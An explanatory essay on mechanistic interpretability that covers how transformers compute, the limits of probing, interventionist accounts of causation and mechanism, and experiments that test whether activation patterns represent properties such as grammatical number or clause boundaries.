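# Identifying representations inside neural networks by causal intervention

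## What is there to find inside a neural network?

A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable numbers. During training, a computer runs the function on examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and shifts every number slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The people who train a network choose how it learns, but they do not write the rules that the finished network follows, and mostly they do not know them. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out what a trained network has learned. One branch, mechanistic interpretability, studies the network's internal computation as well as its inputs and outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys this branch at length.

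One family of methods for studying neural networks uses causal intervention. Researchers change something inside a network while it runs, leave the rest alone, and infer from the effect on the output what the network represents and how it computes. Biologists reason similarly when they knock out a gene to learn what it does. How much such experiments can establish is disputed, and is a question for the philosophy of science as much as for machine learning.

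### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A language model receives some text, such as "The capital of France is", and computes a probability for every possible next word. One such model is GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers and is tiny by present standards.

Software first cuts the text into five tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model looks up a vector for each token, which in GPT-2 small is a list of 768 numbers, and adds a second vector that marks the token's position. At this stage the vector for "is" contains nothing about France, because it would be the same in any other sentence with "is" as the fifth token.

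Each token position has its own running vector, called the residual stream. Every layer uses two kinds of component to read from this vector and add to it.

Attention heads move information between positions. GPT-2 small has 12 of them in each layer. For every position, a head computes three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value. It multiplies the query at "is" with the key at each position up to and including "is" to get one score per position, then rescales the scores into weights that add up to one. It averages the value vectors using those weights, multiplies the average by a matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at "is". If nearly all the weight is on "France", nearly all the information the head adds at "is" comes from "France".

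Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers work on each position separately. An MLP layer multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix, passes the result through a nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. It too adds its output to the stream.

After the last layer, the vector at "is" amounts to a sum:

final vector = starting vector + outputs of all 144 heads + outputs of all 12 MLP layers

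The network uses this final vector to give every word in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) describes a word's logit as the product of the final vector and that word's column in a table called the unembedding matrix. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. Because the final vector is a sum, the logit for "Paris" can be split into a contribution from each head and each MLP layer, ignoring some rescaling along the way. This is a large part of why transformers are well suited to being analyzed component by component.

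*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines how GPT-2 small produces "Paris". Lv and colleagues put 15 countries into 15 versions of the prompt and applied the unembedding matrix at each layer, as though the network ended there. In layer 9 (they count from 0 to 11), the country's name became noticeable at the last position, and in layer 10 the capital overtook it. Two heads, one in each of these layers, gave most of their attention weight to the country's token and copied its name to the last position. A late MLP layer added a vector that shifted the residual stream towards the capital. Lv and colleagues liken this to applying a function, "get the capital of X", to the argument "France". The analogy is not exact, because the head in layer 9 already turns some countries into capitals without help.

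*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) gives a different account of the same prompt in a deeper network. There, MLP layers build up the vector at the position of "France", and heads at the last position then extract the capital from it. The shallower network seems to move the country to the last position before looking up the capital, while the deeper one does much of the lookup before moving anything. Both accounts may well be right about their own network. Both networks answer "Paris", so nobody could tell from the answer which process produced it.

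### Having every number

Weights are the numbers a network learns in training, such as the entries of the matrices in the heads and MLP layers. GPT-2 small has about 117 million weights, which stay the same whatever the input. Activations are the numbers the network computes from its weights and a particular input, so they change when "France" is replaced with "Italy". A network's ability to pick out a property of a text therefore lies in its weights and becomes visible in its activations, as Beckmann and Queloz (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*.

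Anyone with a copy of the network can print out both in full, but Millière and Buckner argue in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* that something would still remain to be explained. One could write a language model down as a single composite function, complete and correct, and still not know why it answers "Paris" to one prompt and something else to another. Statements such as "it multiplies matrices" or "it predicts the next token" are true of every transformer, whatever it does. Millière and Buckner use the term "re-description fallacy" for offering such statements as an account of how a network does something.

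Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Students come to understand this recipe perfectly well, but they understand the trained network far less deeply, even though they have all its weights and elementary operations. Neuroscientists had anticipated the same problem. Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience*, imagined that experimenters had recorded every connection and the activity of every neuron, and asked what understanding would still require. Part of their answer was the ability to say something about a network's behaviour without simulating it in detail.

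Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. They trained small networks to play simple games and gave the weights, about seventeen thousand numbers, to GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, with no tools and no way to run the network. One game was Whac-A-Mole on a ten-by-ten grid. In all three runs, Astra found the nine holes and named the game. This information is visible in the first layer, where each weight belongs to a known square and a known kind of object, and a person can also see it in a simple heatmap. But Astra misunderstood how the game works. The player hits a mole by choosing the action "do nothing" while on top of it. Astra said that the player collects moles by stepping on them, and it mistook the hitting action for one that the player avoids.

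The same researchers also tested a network that Astra had written, weight by weight, to play the game Breakout. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights were nonzero. From those weights and the rules of the game, Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each recovered a Python program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. So a list of weights can come close to being an explanation if somebody put a readable plan into it, which training does not guarantee. The evidence is limited (three small games of the researchers' own, three runs each), but it comes from about the most capable reader of weights now available.

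### Probing, and what a high score shows

A more modest approach is to pick one property and check whether the activations contain information about it. Researchers do this with a probe, a separate classifier that they train on activations labeled with the right answers. The usual probe is linear. It multiplies an activation vector by a matrix, adds a constant vector and applies softmax. If the probe then gives right answers for new texts, the property is decodable from the activations. Researchers have used probes to decode parts of speech, sentence structure, sentiment and many other properties from language models, often with accuracies well above 90%.

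Being able to decode a property from a network does not show that the network represents it. Millière and Buckner give a good example, in which someone throws block letters that spell a word into a pond. With the right apparatus, one could perhaps work out the word from the ripples, because the letters left traces that a powerful enough decoder can use. The pond still does not represent the word, let alone understand it.

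Information theory makes the pond look less like a curiosity. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a paper on how to read probe scores, draws on a result called the data-processing inequality. If an activation h(X) is computed from an input X, then for any property Y

I(Y; h(X)) ≤ I(Y; X),

where I stands for the amount of information that one thing carries about another. No activation, in other words, contains more information about a property than the input text already did. If carrying information were enough for representing, the typed sentence would represent everything that the network does, and at least as well. Even networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, support high probe accuracy.

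A separate worry is that the probe, which is itself a trained classifier, may simply have learned the task. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure this. They used ELMo, a language model from 2018, and part-of-speech tagging, which gives each word one of 45 tags such as "singular noun". They compared this task with a control task, in which they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag for every occurrence of the word. Because these tags are arbitrary, a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and memorising its tag.

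A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes are about equally accurate on the real tags, but the larger one can learn almost any labelling, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points.

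Selectivity can also reverse a conclusion about the network. Linear probes for part of speech were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), which suggests that the first layer represents parts of speech better. But selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suspect that the first layer just makes it easier to identify the word, and that a probe can often predict the part of speech from that.

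Pimentel and colleagues (2020) object in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that control tasks, which use random tags, make an odd comparison because they hardly resemble language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal solver only memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the activations came from a network with random weights. If the probe alone were responsible for that accuracy, the change should have made little difference. Selectivity therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, and is better treated as a warning sign than as a measure of how strongly a network encodes something.

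Even a better probe cannot show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) studied models that pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. A probe could identify the task with 100% accuracy, but transplanting the activations at a single position into another prompt transferred the task in 0% of cases. Transplanting nearly all the positions together did transfer it, so the model may still have used the information the probe found. But the probe's perfect score did not show where to intervene to change the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) provides similar evidence from experiments that split activations into component features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped the model's output substantially more than removing an equal number that mattered only to the probe.

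### From reading to changing

Both of these results came from interventions, which Millière and Buckner, among many others, propose using where probing falls short. To intervene on a variable is to set it to a chosen value from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, give a small example with a network that classifies sounds. While it processed a recording of rain, they replaced the output of its first MLP layer with the output that the same layer had produced for a vacuum cleaner. The logit for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the network's answer changed from rain to vacuum cleaner. A probe could not have shown that the layer's output affects the answer. But they replaced the whole output of an early layer, which may have carried nearly all the information about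 the sound, so the experiment establishes that something in that output matters but not what it represents.

Narrower interventions look more informative. Researchers at Anthropic found a direction in the activations of their model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they fixed the direction's strength at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz regard this direction as a functional counterpart of a concept, which the system uses to produce its output. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) would draw a weaker conclusion. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, they use the example of a model refusing harmful requests. If a probe can read refusal from a layer, refusal is decodable there, but the layer does not necessarily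 represent it. If changing the layer's activations changes how often the model refuses, the activations affect refusal under the conditions tested, but this does not establish that anyone has found *the* mechanism of refusal.

Part of the disagreement is over the word "representation". In machine learning it often means any pattern of activation, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) remarks. Every activation qualifies in that sense, so there is nothing to identify. In the narrower sense at issue here, a representation carries a content, such as France or the Golden Gate Bridge, in a form that the rest of the network can use. The main question is whether a researcher who changes an internal state, and sees the behaviour change as predicted, has identified a representation in this sense.

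There are three problems with a plain yes. First, networks with different weights can compute the same function, and quite different mechanisms can lead to the same behaviour, as the two routes to "Paris" suggest. Second, several explanations of a single network may pass every test that anyone has run. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that controls refusal may be only one of many structures that would do so. Third, people may be unable to follow the steps that matter in a network, even if they know every number in it and can make any intervention.

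## What makes something a cause or a mechanism?

When researchers overwrite an activation and the network's answer changes, they usually conclude that the activation was a cause of the answer. This conclusion relies on interventionism, a view of causation that the philosopher James Woodward worked out in his book *Making Things Happen* (2003). On this view, roughly, X causes Y if some suitable way of changing X from outside would change Y. For example, a low barometer reading predicts a storm because low air pressure causes both, but turning the dial by hand does not change the weather, so the reading is not a cause of the storm.

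### Woodward's conditions

Woodward defines a direct cause relative to a list of variables. X is a direct cause of Y, given the list, if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y (or the probabilities of its values) while other interventions hold everything else on the list at some fixed value. *Direct Cause*, by Eberhardt, explains that adding a variable to the list can turn a direct cause into an indirect one. If the list contains only the country in the prompt and the network's answer (such as "Paris"), the country is a direct cause of the answer. If the list also contains the whole residual stream after layer 9, the country is an indirect cause, because it affects the answer only through the residual stream.

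A variable counts as a cause if changing it makes a difference while the other variables are fixed at some set of values. Fuel level is a cause of a car's starting because it makes a difference when the battery is charged, even though it makes none when the battery is dead. By the same standard, an attention head is a cause of an answer if changing the head changes the answer in even one state of the rest of the network. Nearly every component of a transformer probably meets this standard for nearly every output, so learning that a component is a cause is of little use without also learning how large its effect is and for which inputs.

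Much depends on what counts as an intervention. Let I be whatever the researcher does to X in order to see whether Y changes. Woodward puts four conditions on I:

1. I causes X.
2. I overrides X's other causes, so that I alone fixes its value.
3. I affects Y, if at all, only by way of X.
4. I is independent of Y's other causes, meaning those that reach Y without going through X.

A drug trial breaks condition 3 if giving patients the drug helps them recover because they expect the treatment to work, rather than through the drug itself. An experimenter who looks up the air pressure and sets the barometer dial to match it breaks condition 4, and storms will still follow low readings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives both examples and discusses the objection that the definition is circular. The conditions do refer to causes, so they cannot reduce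 causation to something else. But a researcher can check them without already knowing whether X causes Y, because none of them refers to that relationship.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl has a notation for interventions. He describes a system with one equation per variable, which computes the variable from its direct causes. The operation do(X = x) deletes the equation for X, puts X = x in its place and leaves the other equations alone. If X is the barometer reading and Y is the storm, then

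P(Y | do(X = x)) = P(Y), although P(Y | X = x) ≠ P(Y).

Seeing a low barometer reading makes a storm more probable, but setting the dial to a low reading does not. A probe's accuracy depends only on probabilities without the "do" operator, which represents an intervention, so it cannot settle questions about causes.

### Clean interventions and less clean ones

A neural network is a system of equations, so a researcher can carry out Pearl's operation literally, in a line of code, and with more control than most experiments in biology allow. For example, some heads in GPT-2 small copy "France" to the last position. The researcher can run the network on the prompt about France and replace one such head's output at that position with the vector that the same head produced for "The capital of Italy is". The code sets the head's output (condition 1) and discards the value it would otherwise have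 had (condition 2). It changes nothing else directly, so any effect on the answer has to pass through the head's output (condition 3). The prompt, the earlier layers and the other heads in the same layer stay as they were (condition 4).

Even clean interventions can miss a cause. Eberhardt constructs a system in which X has a direct effect on Z that depends on two hidden variables, U and V. With U = 1 and a third visible variable, Y, held at 1, changing X from 0 to 1 lowers the probability that Z = 1 from 0.8 to 0.65 if V = 1, and raises it from 0.8 to 0.9 if V = 0. Since V equals 1 with probability 0.4, the average with X = 1 is

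0.4 × 0.65 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.8,

exactly what it was with X = 0. With U = 0 and Y = 1, X makes no difference at all. Eberhardt shows that no experiment on the three visible variables, singly or in pairs, can distinguish this system from one in which X has no direct effect on Z.

Such an exact balance is a numerical coincidence, and every variable in a network can be observed. But a researcher who averages an effect over a thousand prompts treats the differences between them much as Eberhardt treats V. A head that pushes towards the right answer on half of the prompts and away from it on the other half will appear to do almost nothing, even if the two effects only roughly cancel.

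Matters are worse when the variable is not a component but what the network represents, for instance which country it takes the question to be about. No single number in the network is "the country". The researcher has to set some activations that supposedly carry it, and the conditions then become hard to guarantee:

- The name may still be available at the position of the word "France", where later heads can pick it up again. In that case the intervention has not overridden the other causes of what the network represents.
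- The inserted vector may carry other things besides the country, such as its continent or its language, and these may push the answer around on their own. Then the effect does not run only through the country.
- Whether the intervention changed the represented country at all depends on whether those activations represent it, which is what the experiment was supposed to find out.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes an attempt at this kind of intervention. Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) wanted to know whether BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, uses the boundaries of relative clauses to choose between singular and plural verbs. In "the man that the boys like is tall", the verb "is" has to agree with "man", not with the nearer "boys" inside the relative clause. The researchers trained a linear probe to detect whether a word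 was inside such a clause, then removed the direction the probe used from the activations. They trained a new probe on what was left and repeated the process several times. Together, the removed directions make up a subspace containing the information about clauses that linear probes can detect. Finally, they took the vector at the missing verb and flipped it within that subspace to the "inside" or "outside" side. Agreement errors became more common when they pushed it towards "inside" and rarer when they pushed it towards "outside", as expected from English grammar.

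Millière and Buckner compare this to an intervention that cuts one variable's links to the system and leaves all other mechanisms intact. The comparison is exact for the vector, but it holds for the information about clauses only if the subspace contains nothing else that affects the choice of verb. The result makes that more believable because the errors moved in opposite directions, as predicted, and arbitrary damage to the vector would be unlikely to cause that. The subspace could still carry something closely related as well, such as how far away the subject is.

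### Red or scarlet?

Even if something in a vector clearly caused the answer, people can describe that cause more or less specifically. The philosopher Stephen Yablo (1992) imagined a pigeon called Sophie, trained to peck at red targets and no others. Sophie sees a scarlet target and pecks. Yablo holds that she pecked because the target was red, not because it was scarlet, since she would have pecked at any other shade of red. Yablo says a cause should be "proportional" to its effect. "Scarlet" is too specific, and "coloured" would be too general, because Sophie doesn't peck at green targets.

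Yablo's verdict on "scarlet" seems too harsh. The philosophers Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober (2012) consider a function that gives Y = 6 for both X = 3 and X = 22. It would be strange to deny that X = 3 caused Y = 6 just because X = 22 would have had the same result. Woodward agrees, and in *Proportionality* (2021) treats proportionality as a matter of degree. "Because it was coloured" is false, as it implies that Sophie would peck at green. "Because it was scarlet" is true but omits that she would also have pecked at crimson. The more of these dependences a claim omits, the less proportional it is.

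An activation vector is like an extremely exact shade of a color. "The network answered 'Paris' because the vector at the last position was exactly this one" is true but too specific, since countless slightly different vectors would also have led to "Paris". "Because the vector carried the name of some country" is too broad, since the name of Italy leads to "Rome". "Because it carried 'France'" seems about right, provided the network responds in the same way to all vectors that carry "France", as Sophie does to all shades of red. Researchers can test this by swapping vectors between prompts. A swap between differently worded prompts about France should leave the answer unchanged, while swapping in a vector from any prompt about Italy should change it to "Rome".

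How coarse the best description of a cause is depends on the effect being explained. If the effect is the word that the network ranks first, "the vector carried 'France'" may be proportional. If the effect is the exact probability of "Paris", nearly any change to the vector will alter it at some decimal place, and only the full list of 768 numbers leaves nothing out. Anyone can print a network's vector, so the coarse description can't be defended as the best available, as it could be for a brain, whose exact state nobody knows. The case for describing networks in terms of features therefore has to rest on which effects people care about and which descriptions they can use.

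A more radical objection is that coarse properties never cause anything. The exact vector already determines what the network does next, so the feature "France" seems to make no further difference. Philosophers call this the exclusion argument, and usually make it about minds and brains. Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replies that it depends on a mistake about what to hold fixed. To test whether a barometer causes storms, one holds the air pressure fixed and turns the dial. But nobody can hold the exact vector fixed and change whether it carries "France", because the feature supervenes on the vector, meaning that it cannot change unless the vector does. Since this test is impossible, it cannot show that the feature is not a cause. Woodward therefore allows that a property can be a cause even though it supervenes on something more detailed.

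### From causes to mechanisms

To explain how a vector's carrying "France" causes the answer "Paris", we need to know the mechanism as well as the cause. On the standard account, by the philosophers Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver (2000), a mechanism consists of entities and activities organised so that they produce regular changes from starting conditions to finishing conditions. In GPT-2 small's route to "Paris", the entities are the two heads and the late MLP layer, and the activities are copying the country's name and turning it into the capital. They are organised so that the copying happens first and puts the name at the position where the MLP layer can use it, since in the reverse order the MLP layer would have no country to work on.

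A mechanism in this sense lets us predict things that we can't predict from a general law or an accurate summary of behaviour. For example, "This network names the capital of any country in the prompt" may be true, but we can't use it to predict what would happen if one of the attention heads stopped working.

Mechanisms can also contain other mechanisms. Biologists may treat the firing of a neuron as a simple step in one explanation and then explain the firing itself by the opening and closing of ion channels. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* applies this to neural networks and concludes that no level of description is the only mechanistic one. An attention head's copying of the country's name is a step in the mechanism that produces "Paris". The multiplication of queries and keys is part of the mechanism for the copying, but an explanation that stops at heads still describes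 a real mechanism.

### Which parts belong?

Not every cause of a phenomenon is part of its mechanism. Cutting the power to the computer would change the network's answer, but the power supply is not part of how the network finds capitals. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Craver proposed a test, which *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* states as two conditions. A thing's activity belongs to a mechanism if the thing is part of the whole and the two are mutually manipulable, meaning that an ideal intervention on the part can change what the whole does, and an ideal intervention on the whole can change what the part does.

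Testing in both directions rules out two kinds of false candidate. The power supply fails because asking about Italy instead of France does not change it in any relevant way. An activation that differs between France and Italy also fails if researchers can overwrite it without affecting the answer, because it reacts to the task but does not contribute to the answer.

*Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, by Baumgartner and Gebharter, identifies a problem with intervening on the whole. If "intervention" has Woodward's meaning, as Craver says it does, then condition 3 requires an intervention on the whole to affect the part only through the whole. But nobody can change how a network gets from "France" to "Paris" while all its components keep working exactly as before. Any intervention that changes the whole also changes some of its parts directly. An intervention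 that directly changes more than one thing in this way is called fat-handed.

Baumgartner and Gebharter derive a dilemma from this. If there are no ideal interventions on wholes, nothing passes Craver's test, and no mechanism has any components. If there are such interventions, then by Woodward's definition the whole causes what its parts do. But Craver meant being part of a mechanism to be a different relation from causing, since a head does not cause the computation it is part of. The philosopher Beate Krickel describes a similar suspicion behind the whole debate, that Craver uses a theory of causes to explain a relation that is not causal.

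Baumgartner and Gebharter show that Woodward's conditions can be loosened to avoid both consequences, but then experiments no longer provide evidence that a part belongs to the mechanism. When a part and the whole change together, the researcher's action may simply have changed both. They propose that if every attempt to change the whole also changes certain parts, however carefully researchers try to separate them, this is indirect evidence that those parts make up the whole.

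Craver, Glennan and Povich reply in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (2021) by giving up the intervention on the whole. They think experimenters never really performed one. A neuroscientist who "activates" spatial memory by putting a rat in a maze is intervening on the conditions that start the process, and recordings from the rat's brain show that these conditions affect the part. Disturbing the part while the rat is in the maze shows that the part affects the outcome. Both are ordinary causal experiments, and neither is fat-handed. Together they show that what the part does lies causally between the beginning and the end of the phenomenon, which on the revised account is what makes the part belong to the mechanism.

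In *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, Baumgartner and Casini dispute the claim that the new account keeps the spirit of the old one. They recall that the old account aimed to describe a non-causal relation and to separate the parts that belong from those that do not. Causal betweenness plainly gives up the first aim. This hardly matters for interpretability, because researchers were already doing the matched experiments, changing the prompt to see which activations respond and changing activations to see whether the answer responds.

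In a transformer, the harder problem is separating the parts of a mechanism from the rest of the network. Because all the heads and MLP layers share the residual stream, almost all of them lie causally between the prompt and the answer, even if their effect is tiny. If that were enough to make a component part of the mechanism for "Paris", the mechanism would include nearly the whole network. Researchers who want a smaller mechanism have to decide how large an effect a component must have to count, and the philosophical accounts don't set a threshold.

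### What "mechanistic" means in interpretability

Many researchers who call their work mechanistic have none of this in mind. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found that the word is used in several senses. In the narrow technical sense, mechanistic interpretability is the search for the causal mechanisms inside a network that lead from input to output. This excludes both tests that only compare inputs with outputs and purely descriptive work on activations, including probing without interventions. In the broad technical sense, any study of a network's activations or weights counts. The word can also refer, in its cultural senses, to any work from one research community that grew up around AI safety, or to all interpretability research.

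Some of the confusion about the term "mechanistic interpretability" comes from its history. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined it around 2020 for research on image classifiers. He wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that influenced a decision and which people increasingly distrusted. When the researchers who used the term moved on to language models, they met others who had been probing and intervening on such models for years without using it.

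Some researchers want an even stricter sense, in which a mechanistic explanation must cover the complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe illustrate the difference with induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue repeated patterns. Given "ABABA", such a head attends to the token after an earlier "A", which helps the model predict "B". This is a causal mechanism in the narrow sense, but it is not a complete path because it doesn't explain how the model recognises that the text is repeating or how it gets from attending to "B" to predicting it. The strict sense would exclude most early work in the field.

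Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a definition under which an explanation has to be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A *model-level* explanation explains the network itself. People mostly deal with larger systems, in which software picks the next token from the network's probabilities, calls tools or runs several models together. An account of why such a system booked the wrong flight may be valuable, but it is not mechanistic interpretability by this definition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that explaining the model may not be enough when the surrounding system is complicated.

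An explanation is *ontic* if it refers to things that really exist. If someone explains that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle, which pushed the pen, the causes are in the right order, but the explanation is not ontic because there is no aether. In machine learning, Varma and colleagues (2023) used a hypothesised "efficiency" of circuits to explain why some networks suddenly begin to generalise long after memorising their training examples. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not count this explanation as ontic, though such explanations can still be useful for prediction.

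A *causal-mechanistic* explanation goes step by step from cause to effect without gaps. For example, heating a metal rod makes its atoms vibrate more strongly, which increases their average spacing and so lengthens the rod. "The rod expanded because metals expand when heated" cites a law but leaves out these steps. "The cube is heavy because it consists of tungsten atoms" refers to real things but also has no steps. Statements of purpose ("the heart exists to pump blood") and mere correlations aren't causal-mechanistic explanations either.

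An explanation is *falsifiable*, in Karl Popper's sense, if some possible observation would show it to be wrong. "This head copies the country's name" is falsifiable because it implies that inserting the head's output for Italy should push the answer towards "Rome". "The head helps with geography" is so vague that almost any result would fit it.

Requiring a chain without gaps is about as strict as requiring a complete path, and few existing results would fully meet that standard. It is more useful as a goal to work toward. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, give a reason to pursue it. Explaining an AI system bit by bit does not show how it works as a whole, and they think safety requires understanding the whole.

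The ontic condition is more contentious. Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that a trained network contains one underlying explanation of its own behaviour, and that a researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer. Matching the network's outputs is not enough. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* rejects the assumption that there is one true way to divide up a network, and recommends judging a division by how well it helps people to understand, predict and control the network. The two views can lead to different conclusions from the same experiments. If two different divisions of a network both pass, at least one of them is wrong or incomplete on the first view, but both may be good explanations on the second.

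## When does an activation pattern represent something?

Saying that an attention head copies the name of a country interprets what its output stands for, but mathematically the output is just a vector added to another vector. Philosophers call the output vector a representational vehicle and the country its content, and they disagree about what connects the two. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* takes three conditions that many philosophical theories share and turns each into an experiment on a network.

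### Three criteria

Suppose a network performs some task, and Z is a property of its inputs, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. On Harding's proposal, a pattern of activations represents Z if it meets three criteria:

1. *Information*: the activations carry information about Z.
2. *Use*: the network uses this information to perform the task.
3. *Misrepresentation*: the activations can, at least in principle, get Z wrong.

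The "pattern" is the set of all vectors that the network produces at one place across the task's inputs. A single vector carries information only in relation to the others in that set.

Probing bears only on the information criterion. The information that activations h carry about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z and H(Z | h) is what remains of it once h is known. A probe's expected loss cannot be lower than H(Z | h), so a probe with a low loss guarantees that the activations carry at least a certain amount of information.

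To test whether a network uses information about Z, a researcher has to reduce that information without changing anything else in the vector, then check whether the output gets worse in a way related to Z. Suppose a network is given "the man with the children" and assigns 99% to "is" and 1% to "are". If it loses the information about grammatical number, the two verbs should end up near 50% each. A switch from "is" to "was" might also count as worse performance, but it wouldn't be evidence that the network had used information about number.

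To test for misrepresentation, the researcher takes inputs on which the network fails, changes the information about Z to match Z's true value, and checks whether the output improves.

Nobody can carry out these tests perfectly, because "everything else" covers endlessly many properties and the information about Z might be present in forms no one has thought to look for. As an approximation, Harding suggests training several probes for Z and several for the properties that should stay fixed. A good edit changes the outputs of the probes for Z and leaves those of the other probes roughly unchanged.

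### Erasing a property, and flipping it

An early method for removing a property is iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*. For a property with two values, it works like this:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations. Its decision depends on how far a vector h points along one direction, w (scaled to length 1).
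2. Subtract that component from every vector: h′ = h − (w · h)w. Now w · h′ = 0 for every input, so the classifier has nothing left to go on.
3. Train a new classifier on the vectors h′. It usually still beats guessing, because the property has left traces along other directions too. Remove its direction as well.
4. Repeat until no linear classifier does better than always giving the most common answer.

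The rest of each vector lies in the classifiers' shared nullspace, the set of vectors that every classifier scores as zero.

The 2020 experiments applied this to GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors, to remove information about whether a word leans male or female. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small non-linear network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. The method had hidden gender only from linear classifiers, so the later layers of a transformer, which are not linear, could still use information hidden this way. Harding also sees the opposite risk, that erasing one property damages another if their directions overlap.

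The experiment on relative clauses in BERT described above flipped a property along directions found in this way. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) used eight directions. It changed the sign of the components along them where necessary and made every component four times as large.

Before any edit, BERT gave the wrong verb form a probability of about 8% in sentences where the two nouns differed in number. Pushing the vector towards "inside" raised this probability, with the largest increase, 14 percentage points, in layer 7 of 12. Pushing it towards "outside" lowered the probability by at most 2 points, because it was already low.

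Several controls make it more likely that clause boundaries were responsible. All the verbs used to find the directions were in the past tense, which kept most information about singular and plural out of the directions. Flipping components in random subspaces of the same size did not produce the predicted pattern. The edits had little effect when both nouns were singular or both were plural, where mistaking the boundary would not change the verb. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, though less well.

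Probes could read clause boundaries in every layer of BERT, but only edits in layers 5 to 8 changed the verb as English grammar predicts. BERT therefore seems to use this information only in its middle layers. Ravfogel and colleagues put less weight on the negative results from the other layers than on the positive ones, because later non-linear steps may transform the edited vector in ways that a linear method cannot anticipate.

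### Readable information that does nothing

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) finds the same gap on a larger scale and shows how easily it can mislead. The study followed six language models of the Pythia family, with 160 million to 12 billion weights, through eight stages of training. By step 1,000 of 143,000, linear probes could read the property that decided the right answer almost perfectly, scoring at least 0.990 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The largest model's own outputs started at 0.524 on the same scale and reached 0.909 only at the end of training.

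Xun then added the probe's direction to the activations. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage, this had no more effect than adding a random direction. It made the answers worse in four combinations from early in training and improved them in one.

Xun edited along only one direction in each case, the one that the probe had found best for reading, and other experiments show that this can be a poor choice for editing. Xun's results therefore don't establish that these models hardly used what the probes could read. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) compares ordinary least-squares probes with ridge probes, which are fitted with a penalty on large weights. In a test case based on a hidden Markov model (a random process with unobserved states), the least-squares probe's error on new data was less than a tenth of the ridge probe's. Editing along the least-squares probe's direction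 had almost no effect, while editing along the ridge probe's direction mostly had the intended effect. So the model was using the information, but the more accurate probe had found the wrong direction for changing it. A probe without a penalty can probably pick up faint but reliable traces that the later layers don't use.

*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports a similar difference in a transformer that directs a taxi through a street network. To "teleport" the taxi, the researchers subtracted the vector for its present intersection and added the vector for another one. The model chose the right move from the new intersection in 93.0% of cases when they computed these vectors from differences between average activations, and in at most 59.0% when they used directions from probes. With vectors for random intersections, the rate was 8.0%.

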